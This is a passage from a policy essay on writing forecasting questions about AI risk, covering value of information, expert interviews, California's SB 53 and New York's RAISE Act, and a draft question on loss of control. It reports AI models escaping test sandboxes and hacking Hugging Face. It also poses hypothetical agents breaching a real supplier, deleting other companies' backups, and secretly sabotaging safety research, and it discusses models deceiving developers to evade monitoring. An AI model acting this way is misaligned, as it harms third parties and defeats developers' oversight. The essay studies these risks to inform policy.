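The questions can differ even more in their value for a decision. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and a $30 billion program would prevent it. The program is worth buying only if the chance of disaster is above 30%, so at 10% the official doesn't buy it. No answer to the benchmark question could change that decision, so the answer is worth nothing. If a model escapes and does serious damage, the chance of disaster rises to 40%, and the program's expected savings exceed its cost by $10 billion. The chance of such an escape is 10%, so the official should pay up to $1 billion to know the answer in time. By the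 same calculation, the nuclear question is worth $60 million.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find informative questions systematically. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then described events that would change that probability, usually at three dates before 2100, and gave a new probability for each event. The researchers call the resulting diagram a conditional tree. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

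Most interviewees gave only rough ideas, such as major progress in understanding how models work. A team of writers turned these into 75 questions with full criteria. The writers compared several ways to measure each idea, imagined cases where the criteria would wrongly give a yes or a no, and considered how hard the question would be to read. They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer nearly certain.

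Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how a yes or a no would change their extinction forecast. The researchers scored each question by the share of the uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove, on average. For comparison, they scored ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. These are the top five from each source:

| Question | Source | Average score |
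|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's rights or access to services, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| A developer has to shut down a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% |
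| OpenAI's "superalignment" effort succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A computer passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

The criteria behind these short titles are concrete. The question about rights resolves yes if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The question about power-seeking resolves yes only if a developer tries to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after the AI has done something like hacking or acquiring significant resources.

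Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that popular questions are a poor guide to AI risk. It is weaker evidence that interviews lead to better questions, because platforms don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction. A fairer test would compare the interview-based questions with ones the same writers designed to be informative without interviewing anyone. With eight forecasters, one person's large change of mind can also dominate an average. The scores reflect how people expect to react to the answers, which may differ from how they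 do react. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as questions resolve from 2030.

The ranking also doesn't account for when questions resolve. Mass deaths from AI would be strong evidence of a threat to humanity, but a government that waited for them would act too late. Planners should look for the highest-scoring questions that resolve early enough for them to act.

Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts, most of whom were very worried about AI, also valued those questions, along with ones about whether developers had aligned their models. A planner who wants evidence that both groups would take seriously should therefore start with questions about concrete harm.

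### Connecting forecasts to policy

Georgetown University's CSET made an earlier attempt to connect forecasts with policy when it launched Foretell, a public forecasting site on technology and security, in 2020. CSET started with a broad scenario, listed the trends that would lead towards it, and found numbers for each trend that people could forecast over months. Worsening relations between the United States and China, for example, might become questions about trade and student visas. The site later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which asked the question about AI in Meta's threat reports.

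Breaking a scenario into measurable indicators lets analysts see early which way events are moving, but an indicator can also change for unrelated reasons. Student visas fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, regardless of relations between the two governments. Analysts can choose among indicators by estimating their value of information, which is lower for those prone to such false alarms because a yes would change a forecaster's mind less.

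Foretell's method doesn't guarantee that anyone in government will use the result. McCaslin and colleagues propose a cycle in which researchers write questions, collect forecasts, and ask which policies would reduce the risk and at what cost. They then take the answers to policymakers, find out what would have been more useful, and write new questions. Researchers would save time by asking policymakers before the first round which decision they face, when they must make it, and what evidence would change it.

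### Rules for writing the question

Most of the specification failures in earlier examples have a fairly simple remedy.

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Ask separately whether the event will happen and whether an institution will recognize it. | Mayland could give 2% to a Millennium Prize solution by 2027 because of the Clay Institute's waiting period, whatever he thought of AI. |
| Ask at several thresholds. | A forecast about a population below 5,000 can be low because of a few remote tribes. |
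| Pin the version of any dataset, benchmark or law. | Scores on FrontierMath rose when Epoch AI repaired the problems. |
| Name a fallback source. | The Loebner Prize ended before any program won silver. |
| Pair a hard indicator with a panel. | The Census Bureau's figure for AI adoption jumped when the wording changed, which a panel would have noticed. |
| Ask for forecasters' own belief beside the scored question. | Readers took LEAP's 23% for the chance of rapid progress. |
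| Set review dates. | OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework, and a question about its risk level ended without an answer. |
| Publish examples of near misses. | People who bet on "AI" as Time's Person of the Year didn't know that "Architects of AI" wouldn't count. |

Some of these rules conflict. Pinning the original FrontierMath would have locked in its faulty answer key, so the question writer also has to say what happens if the pinned version is defective. Every rule also makes the question longer and easier to misread, so the extra thresholds and the question about personal belief usually work better as short, separate questions.

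### What do developers have to report?

Loss of control is a good subject for planners' forecasting questions because it has already begun on a small scale. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment), reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

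Two state laws look like natural resolution sources. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require companies to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models. Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California text, which covers four kinds of incident:

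- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

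New York's definition, in New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), is almost identical.

State officials cited in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) said the Hugging Face hack did not meet California's reporting threshold. The most likely reason is that nobody was hurt. According to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. A forecasting question that used the statutory definition would therefore not have counted this hack.

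A very loose definition would be just as uninformative. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that company officials had told the state about more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If every such occasion counted, the question would almost certainly resolve yes by the end of 2028.

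The reports themselves are also mostly out of a judge's reach:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the developer's report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Can the public request the report? | No, it is exempt from the public records law | No, it is exempt |
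| Yearly summary | From January 2027, anonymized | From January 2028, anonymized |
| If the developer reports under an approved federal rule instead | The law requires no copy for the state | The developer must send the state a copy |

The New York details come from New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Both states send their yearly summaries to the governor and legislators, so the contents will probably become public. But neither law requires a breakdown by type of incident, so a summary might not show whether any incident involved loss of control. Adding the two states' counts could also count some incidents twice, since a developer may report the same incident to both.

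The count could also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If California approved a federal rule as a substitute, its count might fall to zero even if the models were no safer. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and that extension would raise the count. New York legislators are considering a second version of the RAISE Act that would give regulators more authority over model development, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

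The summaries can therefore serve as the hard indicator, but a panel has to decide whether the event happened. California could make its summary much more useful by giving a separate count for each of the four categories. Ziosi (2026) likewise concludes in *Trust but Verify* that the state needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### A draft question

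The draft below follows the eight rules.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Title | Will a frontier developer lose control of a model, with serious consequences, in 2027 or 2028? |
| Criteria | Yes if a frontier model that its developer is training, testing or using internally takes unauthorized action, and this leads to at least one of the following between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028: at least $10 million in damage and repair costs for other organizations; a death or physical injury; or 24 hours in which the developer tries and fails to stop the model. |
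| Lower threshold | A separate question: will such a model enter another organization's computers without permission and expose confidential data? |
| Higher threshold | A separate question: will such an incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage? |
| Definitions | "Frontier model" and "frontier developer" have the meanings in SB 53 as enacted on 29 September 2025. Models still in training also count if the developer plans to use enough computing power to meet the definition. |
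| Judges | Five security researchers, named before forecasting opens and without financial ties to any frontier developer, vote by 30 June 2030 on whether the criteria were probably met. |
| Evidence | The states' yearly summaries, any incident report that officials release, court records, and statements by developers, employees or victims. |
| Fallback | If a state stops producing summaries, the panel uses reports under whatever rule replaces its law. A named alternate takes the place of any panelist who leaves. |
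| Hard indicator | A separate question: will either state's summaries issued in 2028 or 2029 count at least one critical safety incident? |
| Own belief | How likely is it that such an incident will happen, whether or not outsiders ever learn of it? |
| Review | On 1 January 2028, the author checks the laws and sources. Any change applies only to a new question. |

The panel votes late because a developer that discovers an incident on 20 December 2028 has until 4 January 2029 to report it to California. The state might then review the report too late for its January 2029 summary and include it in the 2030 summary instead. The hard indicator excludes the 2030 summary because most of the incidents in it would be from 2029.

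The question about personal belief is meant to show how often forecasters expect incidents to stay hidden. A forecaster might give the incident a 40% chance but a yes vote from the panel only a 28% chance. If they also think the panel would never wrongly vote yes, they expect it to recognize 70% of real incidents. A low forecast is a reason for better reporting laws if it reflects secrecy, but not if it reflects confidence in the models.

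### Three borderline cases

Invented cases can show where the draft needs more work.

Suppose testers tell a model to break out of a sandbox into a fake company network they built. It does, then also breaks into the servers of a real supplier, which spends $12 million on repairs. The answer should be yes, because the testers authorized an attack only on the fake network. But a panelist who remembered that SB 53 excludes some behavior during tests might vote no. The draft needs to state that permission to attack one system doesn't extend to any other.

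In another case, criminals steal a model's weights and use the model to take $20 million from a bank. The answer is no, because the criminals were running the model, not the developer, and it followed their instructions. If the theft of the weights had also led to an injury, California would have counted a critical safety incident, and the hard indicator would have resolved yes while the panel answered no. Readers could tell from the disagreement that the summary may be counting something other than loss of control.

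In the hardest case, an engineer gives an agent the password to a cloud account and tells it to cut costs whatever it takes. The agent deletes backups that belong to other companies, which lose $15 million, and stops as soon as the engineer tells it to. The engineer allowed the access, but nobody asked for the deletion, so it is unclear under the draft whether the deletion was unauthorized. One solution is to call an action unauthorized if the developer's written rules forbid it, or if a reasonable operator would have expected the model to ask first. The question would then probably resolve yes, though the panel would still have to decide what a reasonable operator would have expected.

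The author should publish all three cases and their answers before forecasting opens.

### Tying the forecast to a decision

A planner can decide in advance how high a forecast must be to justify acting. Suppose a serious incident costs other people $500 million on average, and inspections that cost $40 million would prevent a third of such incidents. The inspections are worthwhile if the chance of an incident is above 40 / (500 / 3) = 24%. A state agency could therefore promise to start them if the median forecast stays above 24% for 30 days.

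This promise means that the forecast can change the risk it is meant to predict. Suppose forecasters expect a 30% chance of an incident without inspections and 20% with them. A forecast of 30% would be wrong because the agency would inspect, lowering the risk to 20%. A forecast of 20% would also be wrong, because the agency would do nothing and the risk would be 30%.

The agency can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one assuming it inspects and one assuming it doesn't, and basing its decision on the second. It then annuls the question whose condition wasn't met. But if the forecast without inspections is high enough to trigger them, it will never be scored, so people who want inspections can exaggerate without hurting their scores. If the agency randomly skipped inspections one time in ten even when the forecast was above 24%, some exaggerated forecasts would be scored, but few officials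 would want to explain that policy after an accident. They could instead rely on forecasters with good records on similar questions and require them to publish their reasoning.

Developers could make the same kind of commitment. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company could add a rule to its framework that if the forecast passes 24%, it will cut off internet access for models in testing until outside experts have checked the sandbox. In New York, the attorney general could then seek up to $1 million for a first failure to comply, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

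A company could still abandon the rule, since both laws let it change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, but publication would make the change visible. Enforcement also depends on someone noticing when a company breaks a commitment. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments that covered loss of control and didn't do so for its latest models.

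### Will developers report honestly?

The most serious practical objection is that developers control much of the evidence. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organizations and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Smalley reports that OpenAI also says every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

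Fines alone probably won't prevent under-reporting. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. But a developer can't easily hide an incident that causes $10 million in damage to someone else, because the victim can talk. Both states also accept reports from the public, and employees can come forward. Incidents that stay inside the company are much easier to conceal, so the 24-hour criterion will miss more cases than the damage criterion.

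Developers might also try to influence how the question resolves. A company could settle with a victim for $9 million to stay below the higher threshold, or describe an ordinary test as one designed to provoke an escape. The lower threshold and the panel make such tricks less useful, since a $9 million settlement after a hack would still count on the lower question. No wording removes the incentive completely, and it will grow if the forecast has consequences for the company.

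More reports can also be a good sign, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that doesn't. Anyone using the states' counts to compare developers or years should therefore ask how closely the developers were monitoring their agents.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Writing careful questions takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues call the labor required a primary limitation of their method, which took 24 interviews and then a team of writers. They suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work. For a planner, a panel, three thresholds and published test cases make sense for a few questions tied to expensive decisions. AI agents like those of Bosse and colleagues can write the routine ones.

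Requiring measurable criteria can also exclude important outcomes. When the Forecasting Research Institute defined "existential catastrophe" for its study of disagreement about AI risk, it wanted to include a permanent dystopia. It couldn't write satisfactory criteria for one, so it kept only extinction and an unrecoverable collapse. Its advisers who were worried about AI risk thought this covered enough of the danger. As a check, the institute asked about the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within five years. The medians were 32% for the worried group and 1% for the skeptics, so the disagreement didn't depend on the narrower definition. But that check doesn't cover a world where everyone survives under the permanent control of AI.

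The loss-of-control draft has a similar gap. A model that secretly sabotaged safety research for a year might do no damage that anyone could put a price on, yet it could matter more for alignment than a $10 million hack. SB 53's deception category comes closer to this danger, so planners should ask about deception separately. Where nobody can write good criteria, planners should say so and use written analysis instead of a convenient number.

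Critics also doubt that forecasts change decisions. Some argue that a forecast can inform a policy without helping, because the policy might have been the same without it or might have made things worse. They also object to the field's association with online betting.

Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, agrees with much of this. In a reply to critics, he wrote that forecasting has had far less impact than he had hoped, and that he is unsure whether it will have enough in future. He was also disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. He still thinks the work is worth funding. He says it has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, been used to advise senior US national security officials and contributed to research at government agencies. Most of the details are confidential.

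His best public example concerns benchmarks. Forecasters in the XPT expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact didn't depend on those scores. According to Rosenberg, this partly inspired a large funder, Coefficient Giving, to invite proposals for better benchmarks. That decision fits the idea of value of information, because the forecasts showed that some questions weren't worth asking. But it was about research, so it doesn't show that a government would regulate AI differently because of a forecast.

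Rosenberg suggests comparing forecasting with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose influence is also diffuse and hard to measure. The comparison is fair for a funder dividing up a budget, but it doesn't show that any of the three changes decisions. He also argues that forecasts of what different policies would achieve are often the most useful kind, and that prediction markets have no good way to collect them. He expects AI to make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. That would help with the cost, but officials could still ignore forecasts as easily as before.

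Public commitments would provide better evidence than confidential success stories. If the agency in the example announced its 24% rule in advance, anyone could check whether it started inspections when the forecast passed that level. The agency might have inspected anyway, so it should also publish what it plans to do if no forecast is available.
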